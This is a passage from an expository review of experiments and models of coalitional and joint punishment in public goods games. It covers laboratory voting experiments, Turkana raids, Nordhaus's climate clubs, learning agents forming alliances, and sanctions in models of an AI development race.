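| Tokens spent on punishing each player who contributed more than 15 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 0.25 |

Contributions were almost twice as high when punishment needed two requests as when anyone could punish. The two-request rule was also the only one under which players ended with higher net earnings than in the last round without punishment.

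The last two rows explain part of the difference. A player who contributes all 20 tokens gives up 12, because each token returns only 0.4 to its giver. When anyone could punish, free-riders lost about 12 tokens more to fines than high contributors, so the fines roughly cancelled the gain from free-riding. When players punished in turn, the gap was less than 7 tokens. Under the consensual rule, which required two requests, it was nearly 14, so full contribution was slightly more profitable than free-riding. This rule widened the gap mainly by protecting contributors, since full free-riders lost only slightly more than when anyone could punish.

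The two-request rule protected contributors because few people wanted to punish them at the same time. Of the requests to punish a group's highest contributor, 70 per cent came from a player acting alone, compared with 12 per cent of the requests to punish its lowest. The rule therefore blocked 73 per cent of the punishment aimed at players who had contributed more than 15 tokens, but less than 6 per cent of the punishment aimed at full free-riders.

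The two-request rule filters out antisocial punishment only when antisocial punishers are rare and poorly organised. In Siena, 38 per cent of the students punished their group's highest contributor at least once, but two students seldom punished the same one in the same round. Where more people resent contributors, or where free-riders can agree on a target, two people could easily request the same punishment, and the rule would no longer protect contributors. McCabe and Rand's objection to coordinated punishment concerns this case. Casari and Luini's students could not communicate, so they had no chance to agree on a target.

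Contributions under the consensual rule also varied widely between sessions, averaging 14.1, 11.3, 5.9 and 2.6 tokens in the four sessions. The two lowest averages were no higher than those of typical sessions under the other rules. With only four sessions per rule, a few groups that were enthusiastic at the start could account for much of the average gain, so the estimate that joint punishment doubles contributions is rough.

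Under all three rules, players who had just been fined contributed less in the next round. Players contributed more after seeing others fined, especially free-riders, and less after seeing the highest contributor fined. A coalition that punishes in secret may therefore achieve much less than one whose decisions everyone can see.

### A disagreement about coordination

Casari and Luini also found that when players punished in turn, later punishers did not hold back once others had punished a free-rider enough. Two or more players punished the same target about as often as when everyone decided at once, and the total fines on free-riders varied just as widely. Casari and Luini had expected players to use the information they received, because players who care only that a free-rider loses enough have no reason to add to a sufficient fine. They suggest that people value the act of punishing itself,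 rather than its combined effect on the free-rider.

This seems to contradict Molleman and colleagues, who found that people do respond to one another's punishment. The results may differ because the two experiments attracted different kinds of punisher. In Molleman and colleagues' data, players who were ready to punish on their own ignored the other punisher, and only the reluctant ones followed. In Siena, players punished about 70 per cent of all contribution decisions when they could do so alone, so many of them were probably ready to punish on their own. Some players also prefer to punish when others don't, which would partly offset the followers in an average.

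If Casari and Luini are right about motives, people are less prone to second-order free-riding than the models assume, because they punish even when somebody else will do it. But they also waste effort, since nobody makes sure the fines add up to the right amount. An agreed rule would then help more by directing punishment that people would have carried out anyway than by persuading them to punish.

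### Votes on who may be punished

Groups can also decide together who may be punished and leave the punishing to individuals. *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009) reports 160 group votes on such rules, none of which allowed players to punish people who had contributed more than the group's average.

The working paper version, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), reports that the 160 participants, all students at Brown University, played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 10 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member. Taking 1 unit from someone else cost 0.25 units. The groups held separate votes on whether players could punish members who contributed less than the average, exactly the average, or more.

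Half of the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three in which anyone could punish anyone, and then voted three times. The other half voted from the start, five times in all. Of the 160 votes, 98 allowed punishment of low contributors only and 56 allowed no punishment. The remaining six allowed punishment of average contributors, and four of those also allowed punishment of low contributors. Many groups began by banning punishment, but by the last vote nearly all of them allowed it against low contributors.

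Individual members, however, supported punishing high contributors in 17 per cent of their votes, and low contributors were more likely than others to do so. If these votes had been distributed at random, they would have produced a majority only about five times in 160. Majority voting therefore blocked this minority, as the two-request rule did in Siena.

When anyone could punish, 28 per cent of punishments fell on players who had contributed more than average. Groups that voted to allow punishment of low contributors only ruled this out. Of the 17 groups that could compare the two rules, 14 contributed more in their first three rounds under the restricted rule and two contributed less. Contributions were lowest without punishment, but net earnings were lowest under unrestricted punishment and highest when groups could punish only low contributors.

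Ertan and colleagues also measured how often free-riding was profitable by comparing pairs of players in the same group who had contributed different amounts. Without punishment, the lower contributor always ends with more. With unrestricted punishment, this happened in 72 per cent of cases, and in the first rounds with restricted punishment, in 35 per cent.

Contributing one unit less saved a player 0.6 units. For players below the average, it also added more than that in fines, roughly 0.9 units under unrestricted punishment and between 1.0 and 1.2 under the restricted rule. Players above the average gained by contributing less under both rules. Under unrestricted punishment, they saved the 0.6 units and also avoided nearly 0.4 units in fines. Under the restricted rule, they only saved the 0.6 units, because they faced no punishment for cutting back.

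These comparisons are somewhat biased in favour of the restricted rule, because groups always tried unrestricted punishment first and had more experience by the time they voted. Groups also chose when to adopt the restricted rule, and may have done so when they were already inclined to cooperate. Once they had adopted it, a single player could still punish a low contributor alone, so the experiment is evidence for deciding jointly whom to punish rather than for punishing jointly.

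### Votes for a punishing authority

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues tested common punishment funds in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014). In their experiment, 125 students at the University of Kiel played 35 rounds in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or take part and decide whether to contribute and whether to pay a tax. If at least one player paid the tax, an authority run by the experimenters punished free-riders. In some rounds it also punished players who did not pay the tax, even if they had contributed.

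When the authority punished only free-riders, 61.4 per cent of players contributed and the average payoff was €0.63 per round. Punishing tax evaders as well raised the share of contributors to 96.5 per cent and the average payoff to €0.86. This supports the prediction that a fund loses its supporters unless it fines those who do not pay. The authority never punished anyone who both contributed and paid the tax, so the experiment did not test antisocial funds.

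After 20 rounds, the groups chose between the two kinds of authority for the remaining 15 rounds. In 15 groups, the players took one majority vote that bound everybody for all of those rounds. In the other ten groups, each player could choose an authority every round and played only with those who had made the same choice.

| | One binding majority vote | Free choice in every round |
|---|---|---|
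| Groups that first favoured punishing tax evaders | 12 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of players under such an authority, all 15 rounds | 80.0% | 35.6% |
| Average payoff per round | €0.86 | €0.64 |

All ten groups with free choice had earned more, on average, when the authority punished tax evaders. Most of their members still began by choosing the authority that did not punish evaders. Questionnaires suggest that they hoped everyone would play fair without being forced to pay. The share choosing the authority that punished tax evaders gradually rose, from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five.

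Hilbe and colleagues call the difference in payoffs a democracy premium. But the groups that voted differed from the others in two ways, since their decision applied to everyone and lasted 15 rounds. A player who chooses for one round can try the cheaper authority and change later, while a player who votes once has to consider the long run. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the premium. A long commitment might provide some of the benefit even without a majority vote.

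The vote itself does not seem to have made people more cooperative. Groups earned €0.86 per round when the experimenters imposed the stricter authority, and the same amount after a vote in which most groups adopted it. If people obeyed a punisher more readily because they had chosen it, earnings should have been higher after the vote. However, three of the 15 groups had chosen the weaker authority, and there was little room for improvement.

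*Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) offers better evidence that agreement matters. In the experiment, players could move between groups with different punishment rules and try to agree on how people ought to behave. They soon cooperated with little need for costly punishment. This is closer to what the anthropologists mean by legitimacy, since players agreed on the norm and not only on who would enforce it.

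People in these experiments accepted punishment when a rule limited who could be punished, but that does not mean people like punishment in general. In *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation*, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2019) found that when players could not build reputations, no group voted for a system in which individuals could pay to fine one another. Ertan and colleagues' groups likewise never voted for unrestricted punishment.

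### Raiders who desert

The Turkana are nomadic herders in East Africa with no central political authority. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied 88 recent Turkana raids on other groups. A raiding party has several hundred men, most of whom are not related and do not see one another every day. Each man risks death, but people who did not take part also benefit from the raid. A man who turns back early or hangs back in a fight is therefore a free-rider, as in the public goods game.

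Desertion and cowardice do occur, and the community punishes them with sanctions including collective beatings. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news summary, describes the procedure as informal. No official decides the case, and members of the community at large usually tie the offender to a tree and beat him.

This punishment is literally joint, because one man could hardly do it alone. It also happens on a much larger scale than in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model. The Turkana case fits that model's prediction that punishment can persist among unrelated people once established, but it cannot show how the practice began.

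Mathew collected the data over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she and her assistants recruited herders and worked in a town near the ethnic border because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. The evidence therefore presumably consists of men's accounts of raids and punishments rather than a researcher's observations. People may remember the dramatic cases better than the deserters whom nobody punished.

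Mathew and Boyd claim only that punishment sustains participation "at least in part". The news summary goes further and suggests that fear of punishment alone seems to be enough. The study has no comparison group of Turkana who raid without the threat of a beating, so it cannot separate the effect of fear from that of loyalty or the hope of capturing livestock. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes the usual pattern in small-scale warfare as a surprise attack by volunteers, who are free to drop out beforehand and who gain status or valuables if they succeed. The Turkana case shows that a community can punish jointly on a large scale, but not that collective action on that scale always requires such punishment.

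### Whether punishment is costly outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that economists had misinterpreted punishment experiments. He accepted that people in laboratories pay to punish free-riders and that this raises contributions, but he found little ethnographic or historical evidence that real communities sustain cooperation this way. They mostly rely on sanctions that require little sacrifice from the punisher. On this view, letting players fine one another in an experiment produces behaviour that is rare elsewhere.

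Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* that people in small societies do often punish together, but that punishers don't therefore sacrifice little. The Turkana are an obvious example for their case, because the community does more than gossip about deserters.

Part of the disagreement is about how often punishment happens, but counting cases cannot settle it. Punishment may be rare because it is unimportant or because the threat of it is enough, as with Johnson's single-file rule. To tell which, researchers would have to observe what happens when the threat disappears.

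The disagreement about cost matters more for coalitions. Guala's evidence fits poorly with models in which individuals punish at high cost, but it fits the threshold model, in which acting together lowers the cost of punishment. Molleman and colleagues cite his review among the field evidence for coordinated punishment. If Bowles and his co-authors are right that joint punishment often remains costly, increasing returns may be weaker than Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assumed in 2010.

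The experiments cannot show which of these views is right because the experimenters fixed the cost of punishment. In Siena and in Molleman and colleagues' online games, taking 3 units always cost 1, and at Brown taking 1 unit always cost 0.25, however many players joined in. Players were also anonymous, so a target could not single out a punisher for revenge, the danger that larger numbers are supposed to reduce. Molleman and colleagues suggest further experiments on cheaper joint punishment and on free-riders who gang up on contributors. A direct test would let targets retaliate and measure what each punisher loses as the coalition grows.

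## Who joins a coalition and who stays in it

Members of a coalition give up something that outsiders keep, so each player would rather let others form it. Economists who study cartels and treaties use two tests of whether a coalition can last when players are free to join or leave. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

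### Stability in the five-player game

In the five-player game with 10 units each and a multiplier of 3, each contribution of 10 units gives every player 6 units. If m members contribute and the outsiders free-ride, each member ends with 6m units and each outsider with 10 + 6m. Contributing together is worthwhile only if 6m is more than the 10 units each player would keep if nobody contributed. A coalition therefore needs at least two members, and a member whose only partner leaves stops contributing too.

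| Members | A member has | A member who left would have | An outsider has | An outsider who joined would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 34 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 34 | – | – |

A coalition of two is stable because it would end if either member left. In a coalition of three, each member gets a payoff of 18 but would get 22 by leaving, because the other two still do better by contributing. Larger coalitions lose members for the same reason. Outsiders do not join a coalition of two because their payoff would fall from 22 to 18.

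Even the pair may never form. Everyone would prefer to be one of the three outsiders, and a player who starts contributing alone lowers their own payoff from 10 to 6, so two players have to start at the same time.

A penalty on every outsider changes this if it exceeds the 4 units a player saves by free-riding. A penalty of 3 would attract no extra members. With a penalty of 5, an outsider facing a coalition of two has 17 units and would have 18 by joining. The fourth and fifth players also gain 1 unit each by joining, and a player who leaves the full coalition falls from 30 to 29. The coalition of all five is therefore stable, with no outsiders left to punish.

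### Whether members would carry out the threat

This calculation assumes that punishers lose nothing by imposing the penalty. If a punisher gives up 1 unit to take 3, as in the earlier example, four members who take 5 units from the only outsider lose about 0.42 each, which leaves each with 23.58 instead of 24. Self-interested members will therefore not punish in a game played once, so the outsider stays out and keeps 34, and the coalition shrinks back to two.

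Repetition can make the threat credible, because members recover the 0.42 in the next round if the outsider then joins. A member can leave the punishing to the others only if their combined share is enough to deter free-riding. If four members share a penalty of 5 equally and one holds back, the penalty falls to 3.75, which is too little. With a planned penalty of 6, the other three would still impose 4.5, which is enough, and the fourth could save half a unit without consequence. A penalty that is barely large enough therefore gives every member a reason to take part, but it also fails if one of them makes a mistake.

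Some models assume coalition membership rather than explain it. Hilbe and colleagues assume a binding agreement among allies who use zero-determinant strategies. In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, players decide how heavily to punish, and those selected as punishers must then punish, even though they would earn more by refusing.

### A climate club

A coalition would not need to bind its members if they benefited from imposing the penalty. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, argues that import tariffs can be such a penalty in agreements to cut carbon emissions. Members of his proposed club use a tax or tradable permits to keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

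Without the tariff, coalitions stay small for much the same reason as in the five-player game. Suppose that a cut of x units costs a country x²/2 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of x. A country acting alone then cuts 1 unit. Members of a coalition of m take one another's benefits into account and cut m units each. If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and the others reduce their cuts to m − 1. The leaver's payoff changes by

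(m − 1)(m − 3)/2.

A country's gain from leaving a coalition is negative if the coalition has two members, zero if it has three and positive if it has more. This simplified version of Nordhaus's calculation agrees with his finding that only coalitions of two or three identical countries are stable, however many countries there are. If ten such countries form five pairs, the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth if they do not cooperate.

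Real countries differ, so Nordhaus built the C-DICE model with 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region weighs the cost of cutting emissions against its own benefit from a cooler climate and the tariffs' effect on its income. The model covers a single period and uses data for 2011.

Nordhaus uses a stricter test than internal and external stability, which consider one player at a time. His coalitions are stable only if no group of regions can gain by joining or leaving together. To find them, a program starts with some coalition, picks regions at random and moves each of them in or out. It keeps the change if all the regions that moved are better off, and repeats this until no further change succeeds.

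He ran the model for four target prices and eleven tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. The table shows some of the results.

| Target carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4, with changing membership |

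A tariff of 2 per cent is enough to get every region to join a club with a modest target carbon price, but even 10 per cent is not enough when the target is $100, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target while the harm from a given tariff does not. At medium tariffs, raising the target from $50 to $100 even lowers the world's average carbon price, because so few regions join and those that stay out face tariffs from only a few members.

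Nordhaus also ran the model without a tariff, starting with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Every run ended without a coalition.

### What keeps a country in the club

Nordhaus considers whether the United States would join when all other high-income countries are members and the target is $25. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. The tariff therefore increases the net benefit of joining by $52.3 billion, of which $15.6 billion comes from avoiding losses on its own trade and $36.7 billion from taxing imports from countries still outside.

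Most of the attraction of membership therefore disappears once every country has joined and there are no outsiders left to tax. A member then stays only because of the tariff it would face after leaving. Nordhaus estimates that a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year. Leaving would still save it the same $8.2 billion, since each ton of emissions has the same value in the model however much other countries cut. The full club holds, but the United States, one of its largest members, is better off staying by less than $2 billion a year.

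Nordhaus rules out payments between members because they could make any agreement unstable. If three countries gain 300 units by cooperating, share them equally and decide by majority, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and a rival majority can overturn any other division in the same way. A single carbon price leaves less to bargain over, but it removes a way of compensating countries for which membership is expensive. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they reach a middle income.

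### Retaliation and trade law

Nordhaus expects members to levy the tariff because economists estimate that a small tariff raises the income of the country that charges it. Foreign sellers bear part of the burden because they have to lower their prices. If this is right, members don't need goodwill or a long future together to carry out the threat, and no second-order free-rider problem arises. But sanctions that interrupt trade, such as those on Russian energy companies, usually hurt both sides.

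But outsiders can charge tariffs too. If a small tariff benefits the country that levies it, an outsider gains by taxing the club's exports, which makes membership less attractive. The model assumes that outsiders never do this, so its results show what a club could achieve if outsiders accepted the penalty, but show little about a trade war between two blocs.

A tariff on all goods from non-members would also conflict with existing trade law. It would punish countries for how they produce goods, and a country that narrowly missed the target would face the same tariff as one that did nothing. A duty based on the carbon content of each import would be easier to defend as proportionate, but Nordhaus finds that it would persuade few countries to join, because most emissions come from goods and services that are not traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per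 cent of its electricity.

Nordhaus answers both objections by proposing to change the law openly. A set of "climate amendments" to national and international trade rules would permit the uniform tariff and forbid retaliation against it. But countries would have to consent to the amendments too, so the problem moves to an earlier stage. Nordhaus stresses that international law binds only countries that agree to it. A government that expects to stay outside the club has little reason to give up its right to retaliate.

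He suggests that it might, because every region in his model prefers a club with a modest target and a low tariff to no club at all. Even regions that would not join gain more from the members' cuts than they lose on trade, so a government could accept the rules without intending to become a member. But across all the combinations of target and tariff, excluding those with no tariff, regions are worse off with a club than without one in 12 per cent of cases. These are most often South Africa and the group of countries labelled Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon. A country that accepts the rules in advance might also still retaliate once it faces the tariff.

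Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns that damage to the trading system could outweigh the benefits. Still, the example shows that, without a binding agreement, a coalition's threats are believable only if the penalty benefits the members who impose it and the targets cannot gain by retaliating.

### One institution or many

Nordhaus's club is a single agreement for the whole world. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compare one global institution with many local ones. In their evolutionary model, a population of 100 plays in groups of four. Contributing costs a tenth of a player's endowment. If fewer than three members of a group contribute, there is a probability r, the risk of disaster, that all four lose everything they have left.

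Players contribute, free-ride, or contribute and also pay a small tax for an institution that fines free-riders. The fine is ten times the tax. A global institution fines every free-rider in the population once at least 25 of the 100 players pay the tax. A local institution needs one taxpayer in a group of four and fines only that group's free-riders. Both therefore need a quarter of the players they cover to pay the tax.

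| | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with enough contributors, risk of 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| Groups with enough contributors, risk of 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When the risk is high, fear of disaster is enough to make most groups contribute, and the kind of institution matters little. When the risk is low, the global institution almost always fails. If enough taxpayers appear by chance, free-riders soon vanish, but contributors who do not pay the tax then gradually replace the taxpayers, as in Sigmund and colleagues' fund that fines only free-riders. Once fewer than 25 taxpayers remain, all fines stop at once and free-riders return.

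Local institutions are just as vulnerable to this second-order free-riding, but they do not all fail at once. If 20 of the 100 players pay the tax, the global institution punishes no one, while about 60 per cent of randomly formed groups still contain a taxpayer. With ten taxpayers, about 35 per cent of groups do. Free-riders in those groups keep losing payoff, and the population settles at a mixture of contributors and taxpayers.

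The comparison favours local institutions in one respect, because a single player can found one, while the global institution needs a coalition of 25. The model therefore partly compares acting alone with acting together. If a lone sponsor lacked the resources to punish three free-riders, local groups would also have to find partners.

Each group in the model also has its own target and its own disaster. This fits separate fisheries better than the climate, where a group that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's. Vasconcelos and colleagues nevertheless recommend that countries start with small groups and attempt larger agreements later, if at all.

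Several coalitions can do better than one even without punishment. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) models players who know only what each kind of behaviour has earned on average. Within a single coalition, free-riders receive the same benefit as contributors while giving less, so copying the more successful behaviour always favours free-riding, even when contributing would raise a player's own payoff. When players belong to several overlapping coalitions, the coalitions with more contributors produce more, and players can see that contributing makes a difference. This result requires each player to behave the same way in every coalition, so the model does not cover a country that keeps its promises in one agreement and breaks them in another. In the main simulations, half of the benefit also goes to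 coalition members only.

### Players who refuse partial institutions

People may decline to join even when joining would earn them more. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* with students in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four and each had 20 points per round. Players first said whether they were willing to take part in an institution. Those who were willing then voted, and the institution was founded only if all of them agreed. Its members shared a cost of 2 points and had to contribute all 20, while non-members could contribute any amount.

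In eleven groups, each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player, and in another eleven it returned 0.65. The smallest institution that left its members better off than if nobody contributed had three members in the first case and two in the second. Theory predicts these sizes for players who care only about their own points, for the same reason that only the pair is stable in the five-player game. If the institution is any larger, a member can leave and the others will keep it going.

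Groups founded an institution in 43 per cent of rounds at the lower return and in 61 per cent of attempts at the higher one. Most of these institutions included all four players (83 per cent at the lower return and 68 per cent at the higher). Partial institutions were rare because the players who would have formed them usually voted them down.

| Players willing to take part | Approved at a return of 0.4 | Approved at a return of 0.65 |
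|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to fairness. With three members and a return of 0.4, each member would have had 23.3 points and the free-riding outsider 44. A player who dislikes earning less than others may prefer no institution. In their model, a player must dislike inequality more to reject a partial institution when the public good is more productive, and approval rates were indeed higher at the higher return.

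Players also gave up less by rejecting a three-member institution than it seems. Groups without an institution still contributed an average of 4.2 points per player at the lower return, which left each player with about 22.5 points. On that basis, a player who rejected a three-member institution lost less than 1 point at the lower return and about 5 at the higher one. The players also stayed together for 20 rounds, so they could use a rejection as a bargaining move to make the fourth player join next time. The experiment cannot distinguish this motive from resentment.

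The unanimity rule made rejection even more likely. At the higher return, three willing players approved their institution 37 per cent of the time. If they voted independently, each must have voted in favour about 72 per cent of the time, so a minority of objectors was enough to block most partial institutions.

A coalition can deter free-riding by insisting on full membership instead of imposing a penalty. In the five-player game, a player who left would end with 10 units instead of 30 if the other four then dissolved the coalition. But those four would also end with 10 units each, instead of the 24 they could have had by continuing without the fifth. People who resent a free-rider might accept that loss. Nordhaus doubts that threats to dissolve a coalition can hold more than a few countries together. The experiment had only four players, so its results do not contradict him.

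The option of founding an institution raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. Contributions also rose at the higher return, from 12.4 to 14.1, but this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Members could not break their commitment, so the experiment tests whether people will found an institution but not whether they will enforce its rules against one another.

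### When forming a coalition is itself a dilemma

In a competition for a fixed prize, two players who cooperate may gain at the expense of a third, so everyone has a reason to want a partner. But each partner may still do best by accepting the other's help and giving none. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each, and found that 54 per cent contained such a dilemma for two of the players, given some fixed behaviour of the third.

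They then trained AI agents, small neural networks that learned by trial and error, on a game in which each of three players begins with five chips. On each turn, a player gives a chip to another or throws one away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each receives a third of the prize. Two players who exchange chips receive half each, but one who accepts chips and gives none back can win the whole prize.

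Agents that learned independently soon threw all their chips away. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give chips to the program. So the agents could learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but two learners did not become reliable enough for this to happen between them.

Contracts solved the problem. In one version, two agents that proposed the same exchange had to carry it out. They learned to exchange chips with each other and exclude a third agent that could not sign contracts. In another version, agents could break a contract but lost one point for doing so, twice what each partner earned from a successful exchange. These agents also learned to form pairs, but they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

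The second version worked only because Hughes and colleagues made agents propose matching contracts some of the time until they had learned to keep them. Early in training, agents behaved almost at random and broke most of the contracts they signed, so without this help they would have learned never to sign any. A group that must learn by experience may therefore give up on agreements before it learns that they are useful.

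These results from 2020 come from small networks trained from scratch on one simple game, so they provide little evidence about systems that can negotiate in words or already know what a contract is. The game also penalized broken contracts automatically, so no agent had to decide whether to punish a partner.

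## Sanctions in models of an AI development race

Competing AI developers may all prefer that everyone take safety precautions, yet each could gain by skipping them and finishing first. Some researchers model this as a race in which a team can punish a rival by slowing it down. Punishing is riskier in a race than in a public goods game, because a team that slows itself down to punish a rival may lose the whole prize, while a player who gives up 1 unit to fine a free-rider still keeps a share of the pool.

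### A race between two teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developed the model on which the later work builds. Two teams compete to be the first to complete W development steps and win a prize B. In every round, each team chooses one of two ways to develop:

- A safe team takes precautions, which cost it c, and advances by one step.
- An unsafe team skips the precautions, saves c and advances by v steps, where v is greater than 1.

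The teams also divide market earnings of b in every round, in proportion to their speeds. If they finish together, they share the prize. A team that is unsafe in every round has a probability d of suffering a disaster, in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability is d/2 for a team that is unsafe half the time.

The papers mostly use b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, so an unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100. The table shows a team's average payoff per round.

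| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(v + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − d)(vB/W + vb/(v + 1)) = 152.4(1 − d) | (1 − d)(vB/(2W) + b/2) = 77(1 − d) |

A safe team never wins against an unsafe one. It keeps only a small share of the market, which barely covers its precautions.

### Where unsafe development spreads

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 51 > 77(1 − d), where d is the risk. Market earnings are small next to the prize, so this is roughly d > 1 − 1/v, or a risk above 33 per cent when v is 1.5.

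In this model, safe behaviour is more likely than unsafe behaviour to take over the population if it earns more when half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe. This requires d > 1 − 1/(3v), or a risk above 78 per cent.

| Risk of disaster when v = 1.5 | What spreads | What earns the teams more if everyone does it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
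| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only the middle range is a social dilemma. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, so "society" here means only the developers.

Even when the risk exceeds 78 per cent, safe teams can earn less than unsafe ones if they are rare. In a population of unsafe teams, a lone safe team earns 0.6 and the others earn 77(1 − d), so it does better only if the risk, d, exceeds 99 per cent. Between 78 and 99 per cent, safe development has to become fairly common by chance before it can spread, like unconditional punishment in the five-player game.

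Han and colleagues also add a team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last choice, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In a short race, this strategy leaves both thresholds unchanged, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

Han and colleagues find that with more than two teams, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks and the range in which safety spreads by itself disappears. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If the two-team comparison is extended by giving equal weight to every possible number of unsafe rivals, the upper end of the dilemma range rises from 78 per cent for two teams to 88 per cent for three, 94 per cent for five and 98 per cent for ten. The lower end stays at 33 per cent.

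All this applies to short races, in which the prize is worth far more per round than the market. If the prize is very distant, market earnings and the chance that someone detects unsafe work matter most. In this model, a team caught working unsafely earns nothing in that round. That loss is trivial compared with the prize in a short race. In a long race, detecting unsafe work half of the time is enough for safe teams to prevail at any level of risk, even below 33 per cent, where two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones. A fine on current revenue could therefore deter a developer with a steady business but not one that expects to win a decisive prize soon.

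### Slowing an unsafe rival

In the first extension, sanctions reduce speed instead of revenue. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues add a punisher that always acts safely and slows its rival after any round in which the rival acts unsafely. The rival's speed falls by β and the punisher's by α. Such sanctions include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to share knowledge with the offender.

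Suppose first that both teams lose the same amount of speed, so that α = β. The unsafe team stays ahead and wins as long as it can still move, but it needs more rounds to finish. If R is that number of rounds, punishers are more likely to replace unsafe teams than the reverse when

d > 1 − 1/(v + 2W/R).

In a race of many steps, W/R is close to v − α, so the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/(3v − 2α).

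| Speed that each team loses | Punisher's speed | Unsafe team's speed | Punishers have the advantage above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | below 0 | 0 | 33% |

In the last row, the punishment keeps both the punisher and its rival from ever finishing. The strategy survives because punishers still earn 51 whenever they meet another safe team. Han and colleagues point out that inefficient punishment can therefore work in a race, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas punishment usually has to hurt the target much more than the punisher.

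The results in the middle rows depend on measuring payoff per round. The unsafe team still wins the whole prize, and its payoff per round falls only because it wins later. In a single race whose prize keeps its value, this sanction would delay the unsafe team's win without making unsafe development less attractive.

Second-order free-riders, in this case safe teams that never punish, also appear in the race model. With α = β = 1 and a risk of 75 per cent, the simulated population consists of unsafe teams 34 per cent of the time, punishers 35 per cent and safe non-punishers 31 per cent. Punishers tend to replace unsafe teams but, as in the public goods game, non-punishers can then become common by chance, which allows unsafe teams to return.

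This problem is worse for rewards. Han and colleagues also test teams that give up some of their own speed to speed up a safe rival. Safe teams that accept this help and give none always do better than the helpers, which almost disappear. At the same risk and with the same changes in speed, the population is unsafe 90 per cent of the time. Rewards reduce unsafe development more than punishment does only when helpers lose a lot of speed and recipients gain considerably more.

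### When sanctions prevent worthwhile risks

Punishment becomes much stronger if the target loses more speed than the punisher. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the punisher slows to 0.7 and the unsafe team to 0.5. The punisher wins the race after about 142 rounds and earns roughly 70 units per round from the prize alone. Punishers then take over even if unsafe development carries no risk.

At a risk of 25 per cent, two unsafe teams average about 58 units per round and two safe teams 51, so a population that punishes every unsafe team gives up about an eighth of what it could earn. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. An institution that sanctions all unsafe teams produces the same result. To avoid it, a punisher would have to know whether the risk is above or below 33 per cent, but developers often cannot measure the risk of a new technology until many people use it. Han, Santos and colleagues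 conclude in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that incentives are much harder to set correctly in such a race than in a public goods game, where contributing is always better for the group.

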